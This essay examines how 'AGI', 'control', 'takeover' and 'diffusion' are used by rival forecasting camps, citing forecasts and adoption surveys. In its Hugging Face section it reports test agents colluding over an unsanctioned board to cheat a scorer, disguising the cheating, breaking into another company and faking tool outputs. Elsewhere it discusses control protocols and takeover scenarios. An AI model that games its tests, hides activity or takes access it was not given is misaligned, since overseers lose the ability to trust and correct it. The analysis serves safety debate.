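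"AGI" is also ambiguous about what counts as the system. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. Anyone who counts only the model must conclude that Astra falls well short of that, while anyone who includes the software that keeps its reasoning can say it passes. The second position has some merit, because people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next without writing it down. But ARC Prize needs one simple setup to compare models from different companies, and a maker's own software makes that harder.

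This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that what an AI can do depends on its surroundings, but only weakly, because OpenAI's engineers could supply the missing surroundings themselves by changing two settings, which nobody can do for a hospital.

Under the other definitions, the answer was no or unknown. The definition in OpenAI's charter concerns most economically valuable work, and nobody could have had evidence about that on launch day. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, used a much stricter test: whether Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't.

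The dispute over Astra did little to separate the two camps. In Asterisk in November 2025, they had agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match expert humans on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and even on the third version of ARC-AGI. Astra reached that level before those dates with one harness but not with the other. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that such a result would not show that AI could replace workers.

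### How much of the spread in forecasts comes from wording

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a large survey of AI researchers that shows how much wording can matter. They asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. For "full automation of labour", meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply, the median answer was 2116.

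Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the 69-year gap to a difference between the events, because in their reading full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were told to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore whether anyone had adopted it. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. If so, the two events should happen at about the same time, and most of the gap comes from how the question was framed. Sarma and colleagues also report that framing can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

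Two long-running questions on Metaculus have similar names but different requirements. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The "first general AI system" must pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, do well on programming problems and questions from many academic subjects, and assemble a detailed model car with robotic hands. Neither question requires the system to be able to do anyone's job. In late July 2026, the forecasters' dates were August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second.

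| Event | Forecasters | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus, July 2026 | 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus, July 2026 | 2032 |
| Strong AGI, as the joint statement defines it | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, November 2025 | 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

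Newspapers could report any of these dates as a forecast of "AGI", and a reader who saw only the headlines would conclude that experts disagree by almost ninety years. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence also moved 13 years earlier between one edition of the researchers' survey and the next, so the 2023 figures may well be out of date.

The two camps share a definition of strong AGI, so the disagreement between them looks different. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland differ by five years on when it will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date, but they expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least fifty years, which puts strong AGI after 2075. The camps therefore disagree by at least forty years about the same event. Some of that gap may come from Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AGI depends partly on the environment, but they also give factual reasons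 for their forecast, such as how long AI will take to learn from the real world.

### Essentially contested concepts

In 1956 the British philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain why some arguments about words never end. People argue about whether something is really art, or whether a country is really a democracy, even when they know all the facts and use the language competently. Gallie called such concepts essentially contested. They express approval, and they are complex enough that people can weigh their parts differently, so one person may judge democracy mainly by elections and another by equality. The concepts are also open to revision as new cases come up, and each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. Gallie also required that the rivals all look back to a shared exemplar, an original case that everyone accepts, because without one they might be talking about different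 things.

Aguilera Briones applied this idea to AGI in June 2026. On this account, "intelligence" is a term of approval, complex, open to revision and knowingly disputed, so new evidence about what AI can do is unlikely to end the argument. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets the exemplar condition. There is no agreed example of AGI to look back to. Human intelligence is the obvious candidate, since all the definitions the paper scores compare machines with people, but a human is an exemplar of intelligence, not of AGI.

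Gallie's idea fits some users of "AGI" better than others. People who argue about democracy do not usually offer to call it something else, because they want the approval that comes with the name. OpenAI's president and its investors have a similar reason to care whether Astra is "AGI". The fast-takeover camp mostly has no such reason, and Kokotajlo's team now forecasts an "automated coder" instead. Narayanan and Kapoor would be happy for policymakers to ignore the term. Since both sides would give up the word, it is probably not the source of their disagreement.

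Aguilera Briones does not offer another definition as a remedy. The paper proposes a procedure for judging definitions, called DAF-AGI, with five criteria that a user rates low, partial or high:

- whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test
- whether the definition requires breadth
- whether it states what part autonomy plays
- whether it specifies which humans are the standard of comparison
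- whether it keeps its meaning over time

A separate audit rates each definition on five questions: who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check it, and who can change it. It gives no total score. The psychometric and skill-learning definitions do best, with three high marks and two partial ones each. The definition of AGI as beating people at some selection of tasks does worst, with one partial mark and four low ones.

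Aguilera Briones applies the procedure to a claim common between 2023 and 2025, that existing models were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The psychometric group also compares models with a well-educated adult, but it requires them to match that adult across the whole cognitive profile, and the models failed its tests. The claim sounds strong because the standard of comparison is demanding, but it applies that standard only to a convenient list of tasks.

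The audit is the more useful half of the proposal. In Astra's case, it highlights that the company that built the model also wrote the best-known definition of AGI, announced the verdict through its president, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons to want a verdict from someone else, though they don't make Brockman wrong.

The ratings are less reliable. Aguilera Briones assigned all of them alone and says others still need to test the procedure. Astra's results also reveal a problem with one rating, the high mark for testability that the skill-learning definition received because it comes with the ARC benchmarks. Aguilera Briones cites a best score of 24% in a 2025 competition on the second version of the test as evidence against the claim that AGI had arrived. OpenAI now reports 95% for Astra on that version, though under different conditions, and ARC Prize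 still doesn't call the model AGI. When ARC Prize launched the third version, it said a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The benchmark can therefore show only that a system is *not* AGI, and people who agree about the scores may still disagree about whether the definition is met.

### Does the word keep the camps apart?

The four questions for a disputed word show fairly clearly that most of these definitions are different senses of one ambiguous word. The definitions sort cases differently, as Astra shows, and some overlap only in part, which was the warning sign with Ptolemy's and Copernicus' planets. But Copernicus could not add Ptolemy's "planet" to his own vocabulary without also expecting the sun to circle the earth, whereas a person can say that a system is AGI in the psychometric sense and not in the economic one, whatever they believe about machines. *From Mimicry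 to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) suggests that the competing definitions may be "answers to different questions posed in the same word". This kind of ambiguity is a nuisance, but an adjective or a sentence of definition removes it.

The parties also have enough in common to contradict each other. They have no agreed example of AGI, but they can all point to Astra, and they agree on its score. Most of them also agree on the rules of evidence, since both camps had said beforehand what mastering the benchmark would and would not show. They weigh the evidence differently, inferring more or less from a high score.

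The ambiguity of "AGI" may make the camps look further apart than they are. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, the AI advisers that Narayanan imagines company chiefs relying on would be AGI or close to it, though they might not meet a technical definition because they only give advice. If so, he could expect AGI in the psychometric sense fairly soon and still deny that OpenAI's "highly autonomous" kind was coming. Kokotajlo would disagree with him only about the second kind.

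Narayanan and Kapoor's relational view of AGI is the only case in which a definition may not settle the disagreement. They explain AGI through other terms that the camps also dispute, above all diffusion and the difference between capability and power. They call it a category error to ask whether a laboratory system outperforms people at their jobs, a question the fast-takeover camp considers sensible and urgent. This comes closer to Kuhn's incommensurability than anything else in the argument about AGI. The mismatch is still local, because both sides can ask how a system trained mostly in a laboratory would do in a hospital after a month of practice, and wait for the result.

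Microsoft and OpenAI faced this problem in their contract, which reportedly defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems generated more than $100 billion in profit. The Substack post *Why there is no AGI* says that OpenAI's board also had the right to declare that AGI had arrived, which would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. According to the post, the companies replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032 in April 2026.

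## "Control" and "takeover": who or what holds power

Both camps want people to stay in control of AI, as they wrote jointly in November 2025, but they disagree about how hard that will be. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "control", which Narayanan and Kapoor use far more broadly than Kokotajlo and his colleagues do. "Takeover" has a similar problem, because a takeover is one possible result when control fails.

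### Two uses of "control"

In the future that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, control is mostly ordinary work. People and organisations direct AI systems and limit what they can do, and this takes up a growing share of people's jobs. One of their examples is a nuclear reactor, where some adjustments must happen faster than a person can react. Engineers automate those adjustments with narrow tools, and humans stay in charge of the whole system.

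Control can be legal or organisational as well as technical. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and call for corporate governance standards and research into better ways of controlling capable agents. None of these measures requires an AI to have the right goals. A year earlier, in the AI as Normal Technology guide, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

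The fast-takeover camp usually means something narrower by "control". In a 2023 paper, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used "AI control" for safety measures that work even if the AI is deliberately trying to defeat them. By this standard, a garden fence that keeps in a wandering dog counts as control only if it would also hold a prisoner who had spent a month studying it.

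In the joint statement in Asterisk, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland accept that such measures can help with weaker AI systems but expect them to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman. They therefore think solving alignment is extremely important for strong AGI. Someone might expect this failure by analogy with chess, where a beginner cannot set up a defence that a grandmaster will never get through, because the beginner guards only against attacks they can imagine.

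Narayanan and Kapoor would let the beginner use a chess computer, because they compare AI with people who have their own AI tools. They concede that in chess the human can do little better than defer to the computer. But they think few real tasks are like chess, and they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capabilities if companies and governments invest in it. Whether that optimism is justified depends largely on whether containing a hostile AI is one of the tasks that resemble chess.

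### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor restate the worry about superintelligence in two steps. Capability brings AI systems power (the ability to change their environment), and with enough power they escape human control. An accountant who knows how to empty a company's bank account has the capability to do it, but not the power without the password.

The two authors don't expect capabilities to stop growing, so they want to keep very capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. They think people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about doing this and concentrate instead on alignment, so that a powerful system won't act against human interests.

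This describes the fast-takeover camp fairly well, but not completely. In Asterisk, Kokotajlo and his co-authors also signed the advice not to give AI systems enough power to pose a catastrophic risk if misaligned. They too want to keep capability separate from power for now, but they doubt that the separation will last. One reason is that a system can be good at gaining power. If the accountant can guess the password, or charm a manager into revealing it, she can get access without anyone granting it.

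Both sides can distinguish capability from power, but they disagree about how easily the first leads to the second. That probably depends on the kind of power. A system skilled with software can break into a badly protected computer, but that skill can't give it a licence to practise medicine. A persuasive system might, however, get people to change the licensing rules.

### Takeover as an event, and power as access

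Members of the fast-takeover camp use "takeover" to mean an event in which AI systems seize power from humans. Because an event has a date, Paul Christiano can say that an attempt might come as early as 2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor's picture leaves less room for an AI takeover. They see power as belonging to institutions and to whoever has access to money, machines and legal authority. An AI system could gain great power only if people granted it access many times, and they could refuse each time. They also reject the notion of "AI itself as an agent in determining its future". On that view, "the AI took over" is a misleading way to report that people gave AI systems too much power without checking them enough.

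The two views are closer than they sound. In the "race" ending of "AI 2027", the American government and military come to rely on a system that hides its real aims, and people willingly give it much of the power that it later uses against them. Narayanan and Kapoor could read this as a story about people handing over power, and they would object mainly to how readily they do so. Kokotajlo's team would answer that a system much cleverer than its supervisors can give them excellent reasons to hand it over.

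Kapoor and Narayanan also object to treating every rogue agent as inherently catastrophic. They think people in AI safety do this because they assume a rogue agent would cause an endless list of harms. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each one. Someone in the fast-takeover camp can reply that a system able to outthink its makers may do something nobody had identified as a risk.

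### Takeovers by people, and takeovers by nobody

Coups that people carry out with AI fit neither picture. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe them in a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. A leader who could replace them with AI systems would no longer need their consent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI workforces loyal to one person, loyalties that someone secretly builds into a system, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

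The AI in such a coup may do exactly what its owner asks, and measures that stop an AI from disobeying would help the plotters. Humans also partly keep control in the broad sense, since a very small number of people still direct the machines. Anyone who asks whether humans control AI therefore has to specify which humans.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, also in 2025, described "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose power without anyone seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems fill those roles, governments and companies need people less, and ordinary people lose influence. For instance, a state that gets most of its money from taxing a few AI companies has less reason to keep its other taxpayers content.

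Every step in this process can be legal and sensible in itself. Someone watching for a hostile AI would see nothing wrong, and neither would someone who checked only whether each grant of access was properly approved. Kulveit and his co-authors, like Narayanan and Kapoor, look for power in institutions and expect it to shift gradually, but they agree with the fast-takeover camp that people could lose it permanently.

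### What the agents did at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. OpenAI and outside investigators agree on the main facts. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, apparently several days before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

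OpenAI then let in three investigators, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood. They worked on its premises for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. The agent that set up the board had concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately. Within four hours the agents had found a way of cheating that worked for the whole test. They wrongly expected the automatic scorer to fail any agent that obviously used it, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Some agents ended their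 own runs to find out for the others how the scorer worked.

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which was an offshoot of this effort. Judging by their written reasoning, their most common motive was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The full version of the *Brief independent investigation* quotes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

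OpenAI limited the investigators to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or check the company's own report, so much of the evidence about security failures comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate them. In its technical report, OpenAI says that agents used an internal software store to communicate in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

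### Facts, labels and causes

Members of both camps wrote about the incident. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", published *The Hugging Face Incident* on Astral Codex Ten before the August reports came out. He listed the mitigating factors: it was a hacking test, OpenAI had turned off some of the usual guardrails, and it may have set up the testing environment badly. He still thought that anyone who called it anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue was missing the point.

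Some people had said that the AI was only doing what OpenAI told it to. Alexander answers that misalignment was always going to look like this. In the best-known thought experiment, somebody tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the whole world into paperclips. "AI 2027" had predicted something similar on a smaller scale. It said that a model trained only to predict text mostly imitates people, but that training models to complete tasks as well would give them goals based on task success. In July, the agents broke into another company in order to succeed at a test.

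In September, Kapoor and Narayanan described the incident as both an alignment failure and a security failure. They were trying to find a middle ground between AI safety researchers and cybersecurity practitioners, many of whom blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. They think it was primarily a security failure and that known control methods would have prevented it.

The two readings differ on one point of fact. Alexander, relying on early accounts, wrote that the AI was looking for the answer key. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the agents were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them, which matches the most common motive found in the later investigation. Some agents did look for solutions to particular tasks, so Alexander was partly right. The readings differ on this point because he had less information, not because he had a different worldview.

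The labels cause more confusion, since Alexander uses "rogue" in two senses in the same post. He first calls the AI rogue. Near the end, he accepts a distinction, which he credits to Samuel Hammond, between an AI that merely misbehaves, "as in this incident", and a truly rogue AI that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. Only the looser sense applies to the July agents. Kapoor and Narayanan put "rogue" in quotation marks but readily call the episode a loss-of-control incident.

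"Misaligned" is also ambiguous. Nobody disagrees about what the agents did, but OpenAI called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", whereas Alexander thinks the agents pursued their tasks too eagerly. Alexander is right if the goal of a test is to get a high score, but OpenAI is right if the goal is to find out how well a model can hack, because cheating defeats that purpose.

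The term "loss of control" has become common among academics, AI companies and governments, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues point out in *Reframing AI loss of control* (2026). The paper's subtitle mentions having control as well as losing it, a reminder that people must have control before they can lose it. OpenAI's agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training as early as May, so it is fair to ask how much control OpenAI had over them when the July tests began.

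A graded scale might prevent some of these disputes. The scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* runs from Level 0 (the normal operation of AI systems) to Level 5 (a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms of control). With such a scale, people can call what happened in July a minor loss of control without implying that a takeover has begun.

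The camps also largely agree that the incident had two causes, the model's misalignment and weak controls around it. On the safety side, the blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, blamed a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" on top of the misalignment. Kapoor and Narayanan think extra money will do more good if companies spend it on controls around the model rather than on better alignment. They describe the safety community as expecting agents to learn to reason covertly, and incidents to become more widespread and damaging as agents become more capable. Both sides can state that forecast in the same words.

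Writers outside the two camps disagreed more about how to describe the agents. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, borrows the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who coined it for accidents that complex systems are bound to produce. This is yet another sense of "normal". The paper compares the accident to the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that spread much further than its author intended.

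Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that the agents violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating, but finds little evidence that they acted "of their own volition". This looks like a case of theory-laden observation, since "covered up" already suggests an intention. The two sides can have the practical dispute without the word "volition", since the article also says that software doesn't have to be autonomous to do terrible damage.

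### Evidence about the link from capability to power

The July incident bears directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's chain. Nobody gave the agents access to the internet or to Hugging Face's servers. They used their skills to get it themselves, as the fast-takeover camp expects capable systems to do. But they gained little power, and according to Kapoor and Narayanan, OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. The incident showed that agents can turn skill into access when precautions are poor, but it left open whether adequate precautions would prevent this.

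Kapoor and Narayanan changed their minds on several points. They had written in the AI as Normal Technology guide that risks arise when AI is deployed, "not when it is developed". But OpenAI had not released the main model in the attack, and they now concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation. They also admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They had underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so how quickly it could improve in a field such as cybersecurity.

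A year after writing that control required no scientific breakthroughs, they now say that it "is not a solved problem" and that new research is necessary as agents improve. They also call AI control "security for AI agents", which is close to the narrow sense that the other camp uses.

### One sense inside the other

Four cases, some real and some invented, show where the two senses of "control" differ. The verdicts follow from the definitions, and neither side has judged all four cases.

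| Case | Narrow sense: do the measures hold against a hostile AI? | Broad sense: do people direct and limit the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No | No |
| A hospital's AI, with no hidden aims, prescribes wrong doses because nobody checks it | Not tested | No |
| A general uses obedient AIs to seize the government | Yes | Yes, but only the general does |
| A government hands its decisions to AIs that it has good reason to trust | Not tested | No, by choice |

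In the narrow sense, "control" means measures that would hold against a hostile AI system. The broad sense includes these along with every other way people direct and limit AI, so an adjective such as "adversarial" is enough to mark the narrow one. Kuhn's "planet" was a harder case because the two kinds it named only partly overlapped. Still, someone who misses the difference may think Narayanan and Kapoor are promising that existing methods will hold against a superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as people usually conceive of it.

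The joint statement in Asterisk is good evidence that the camps are talking about the same things. It advises people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, calls for ways of controlling AI "that will work even without solving the alignment problem", and warns against relying on alignment as the last or only line of defence. By agreeing to this, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the fast-takeover camp's worry about misaligned systems, and Kokotajlo's side accepted that limiting an AI's power can make it safer.

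They also agree on examples of critical systems that current AIs should not control, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. Here "control" means power an AI might have over the world, whereas in "controlling AI systems" it means power people have over an AI. Both senses appear within a few paragraphs, but readers are unlikely to be confused.

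OpenAI's tests fell short of the shared advice. Eight months after the statement came out, OpenAI ran highly capable agents with reduced safeguards and, by thezvi's account, without human monitoring for days. Someone in either camp could have criticised this in advance without first settling what "control" means.

The agreement about critical systems covers only current AIs. In a footnote, the "AI 2027" team adds that it may make sense to hand important decisions to AIs one day, after somebody has rigorously shown that they are aligned or under adequate control. The team thinks nobody is close to showing this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to keep the job of controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. The last row of the table therefore shows a real disagreement. If people handed power to trustworthy machines, the "AI 2027" team might call it a success, while Narayanan and Kapoor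 would say that people had given up control. That difference is partly about values, so clarifying the terms would not resolve it.

The definitions depend to some extent on other disputed words. The narrow sense matters most if AI becomes superhuman, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual idea of superintelligence. But both sides can avoid the word "superintelligence" and ask whether a given set of safeguards would stop a given agent.

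They also accept much of the same evidence, though they weigh it differently. Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured that, when the public learned what the agents were doing, the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. Greenblatt's account partly supports this. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked outputs from the agents' tools, but the fakes were obvious tests, and the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive humans.

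Alexander asks whether a smarter version would have covered its tracks. He cites an earlier case at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos stumbled on an answer key and then, according to a tool for reading a model's internal processing, thought about how to cover its tracks. He also admits that he can't explain another case, in which the same model posted details of its own exploit on public websites. The known incidents are a biased sample because people hear only about the agents that somebody caught.

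## "Diffusion": availability, use or economic change

Some writers report that AI is spreading faster than almost any earlier technology, while others report that it is spreading slowly. Both can cite respectable surveys, because people use "diffusion" to mean at least five things.

| What people call diffusion | What has to happen | How people measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A company puts a capability into a product | Number of people who can open it |
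| Use | People try the product and keep using it, a little or a lot | User counts, surveys, hours of use |
| Reorganised work | Firms change who does what | Business functions that rely on AI |
| Economic effect | Output or profit changes | Company accounts, productivity statistics |
| Spread between countries | Chips, models or know-how cross borders | Exports, or the months a rival needs to catch up |

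The last sense is used mostly in a separate argument about trade and security. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" that limited exports of advanced chips, and the Trump administration dropped it in May. Slides that Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference advise governments to "promote diffusion, not innovation". Narayanan and Kapoor mean diffusion among firms and workers, so this advice is not the opposite of the Biden policy, though it may sound like it. They draw partly on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose 2024 book, according to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, is about how the spread of technology through an economy affects competition between great powers.

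Narayanan and Kapoor think that diffusion between countries is fast, but they expect diffusion through the economy to take decades. In their reply to Thompson, they wrote that rival states can match the most advanced AI capabilities within months. The two claims are compatible because a government can copy a model long before its hospitals learn to use one.

### "Deployment is not diffusion"

Narayanan's slides assign a different measure to each stage of the normal-technology chain. Benchmarks measure methods. Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without an AI tool, measure applications. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure adaptation. A high benchmark score is therefore evidence about methods but provides very little evidence about adaptation.

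The slogan "deployment is not diffusion" comes from the AI as Normal Technology guide. A company deploys a capability by making it available to users, and can now do so for hundreds of millions of people almost at once. In the guide, diffusion depends on how many people use the capability, for how long and for what.

Factories that adopted electricity had the same gap between having a technology and benefiting from it. As Tim O'Reilly recounts in a write-up of his interview with Narayanan, early electrification gave factory owners little advantage. The large gains came once they used electricity to power small, specialised machines around the factory. Diffusion would have looked much faster to someone counting factories with electric power than to someone counting factories that had been rearranged in this way.

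Even people who accept this theory apply the word to different stages. In the guide, diffusion covers the third step, learning by users, and the fourth, change by organisations. In the interview, Narayanan calls only the third step diffusion and the fourth adaptation. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that he and Kapoor reviewed in draft, calls the third step adoption and the fourth diffusion. The steps are the same in each case, so the different labels do little harm.

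### Counting ChatGPT's users

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months, and a popular chart compares this with the years that Instagram, Netflix and others took. The guide objects that social networks are of little use until a person's friends join, that Spotify was at first invitation-only, and that Netflix charged a subscription. It adds that two months is too short for people to change how they work, and that a year later ChatGPT had grown only to about 200 million users.

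That last point has not held up well. ChatGPT's growth slowed after the first rush but then picked up again. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cites press figures of 110 million users in January 2024, 350 million that December and 500 million in April 2025. By September 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also compares ChatGPT with household technologies. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American homes, and later inventions generally spread faster. If that trend had continued, a product launched in 2022 would have needed about eight years to reach 10% of Americans and ten and a half to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its launch, and 30% about six months later. It concedes that such comparisons depend on how people define "diffusion".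 Wiring a house is also a much bigger commitment than opening a free website, and only about 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying for it in April 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure diffusion by hours of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each end of that range is exactly a quarter of the corresponding hours figure, so the gain seems to have been calculated by multiplying hours of use by an assumed 25% improvement, rather than by measuring what people produced.

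Alexander replies for the AI Futures Project that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. He also mentions the suspicion, which the government denies, that a White House official got the 2025 tariff rates from a chatbot. If that were true, one short session would have affected world trade. Hours of use are a sensible measure for judging how AI will affect jobs, but a bad one for judging whether it influences important decisions.

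The slow side points to how few people use "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Narayanan told O'Reilly that, by Altman's own admission, fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7% of paying ones used a thinking model on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released its first. He took this as evidence that the real bottleneck is changing habits and learning skills.

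But GPT-5 then began switching between models automatically, and according to the guide, the use of thinking models rose dramatically. Because this rise came from a change to the product rather than from users learning a new skill, the low figure probably reflected the old design as well as people's habits. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan also pointed out that someone who wants to fix a bike chain or plan a trip doesn't need a thinking model, so a low figure for the most advanced models is compatible with a great deal of ordinary use.

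### Doctors, and who sets the pace

The two camps also cite different numbers about doctors. The guide discusses an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, which included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Alexander cites a study from about the same time in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Alexander, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, says this number feels right, though the Bay Area is not typical.

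A second opinion on a diagnosis is a kind of clinical decision, so 12% and 76% are surprisingly far apart. The figure evidently depends heavily on which doctors researchers ask and what they count.

The numbers reflect a disagreement about whose behaviour matters. Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, and cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

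Alexander considers these examples relics of the 2010s. A hospital that wanted such a tool had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its computers and train its staff. Today a doctor who wants a second opinion can type a question into ChatGPT, perhaps without the hospital ever knowing. He argues that people can fit AI into their existing jobs with almost no effort because it can work somewhat like a human assistant. He cites surveys in which 62% of programmers used AI to help with code, and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. He concludes that the most aggressive users set the speed of adoption.

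This is a good argument about use, but a weaker one about reorganised work. A doctor who consults a chatbot between patients still works in the same hospital under the same rules. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on hospitals changing, because his main example is the AI companies. They are lightly regulated and skilled at using AI, and nothing in particular stops them from using their newest models immediately.

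### How a new question nearly doubled AI adoption

Since September 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. At first it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used AI only to write its advertisements could reasonably answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, so the same firm could answer yes.

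| Date | What the Bureau asked about | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| December 2025 | Any business function | about 18% |
| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| July 2026 | Any business function | 22% |

The first three figures come from the Economic Innovation Group, a policy organisation, and the May figure from Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Between September and November 2025, the share of firms using AI rose by about seven points. Under the old wording of the question, it had been rising by 3.9 points a year, so two months of ordinary growth would explain less than one point of that. The new wording explains most of the rest. From November to July, real adoption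 added only four or five points, less than the change of wording did.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, shows that the effect varied by industry. The new question raised the reported rate of AI use by 10.6 percentage points (47%) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. These figures imply that professional services firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI on the old question, and less than three times as likely on the new one.

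Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have more than doubled in ten months, which is false. Even careful readers can describe the trend in opposite ways. The old figure rose by 68% in its last year, while the new one rose from 17.3% to 22% in eight months, or about 43% a year, so growth seems to have slowed by more than a third. Measured in percentage points, growth seems to have sped up, from 3.9 a year to about 7.

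Allen also compared the Census figure with two other surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of workers were at firms that used AI in some form. Adoption rates depend heavily on whether researchers count firms or people. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with ten workers each and one firm with a thousand. If only the big firm uses AI, adoption is 1% by firms but about 50% by workers. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. Of these firms, 37% used AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

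Allen thinks such differences in whom the surveys cover probably explain most of the variation. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census Bureau's own data, weights firms by number of workers and gets only 32%, still far below the 78% from a survey of executives. Other explanations Allen mentions must therefore matter a good deal, such as the wording of the questions and the pressure on executives to say they use AI.

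### From use to profit

Most of these figures count a firm as a user however little AI it uses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau lists. Individual use is also often light. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, and 12% used it daily.

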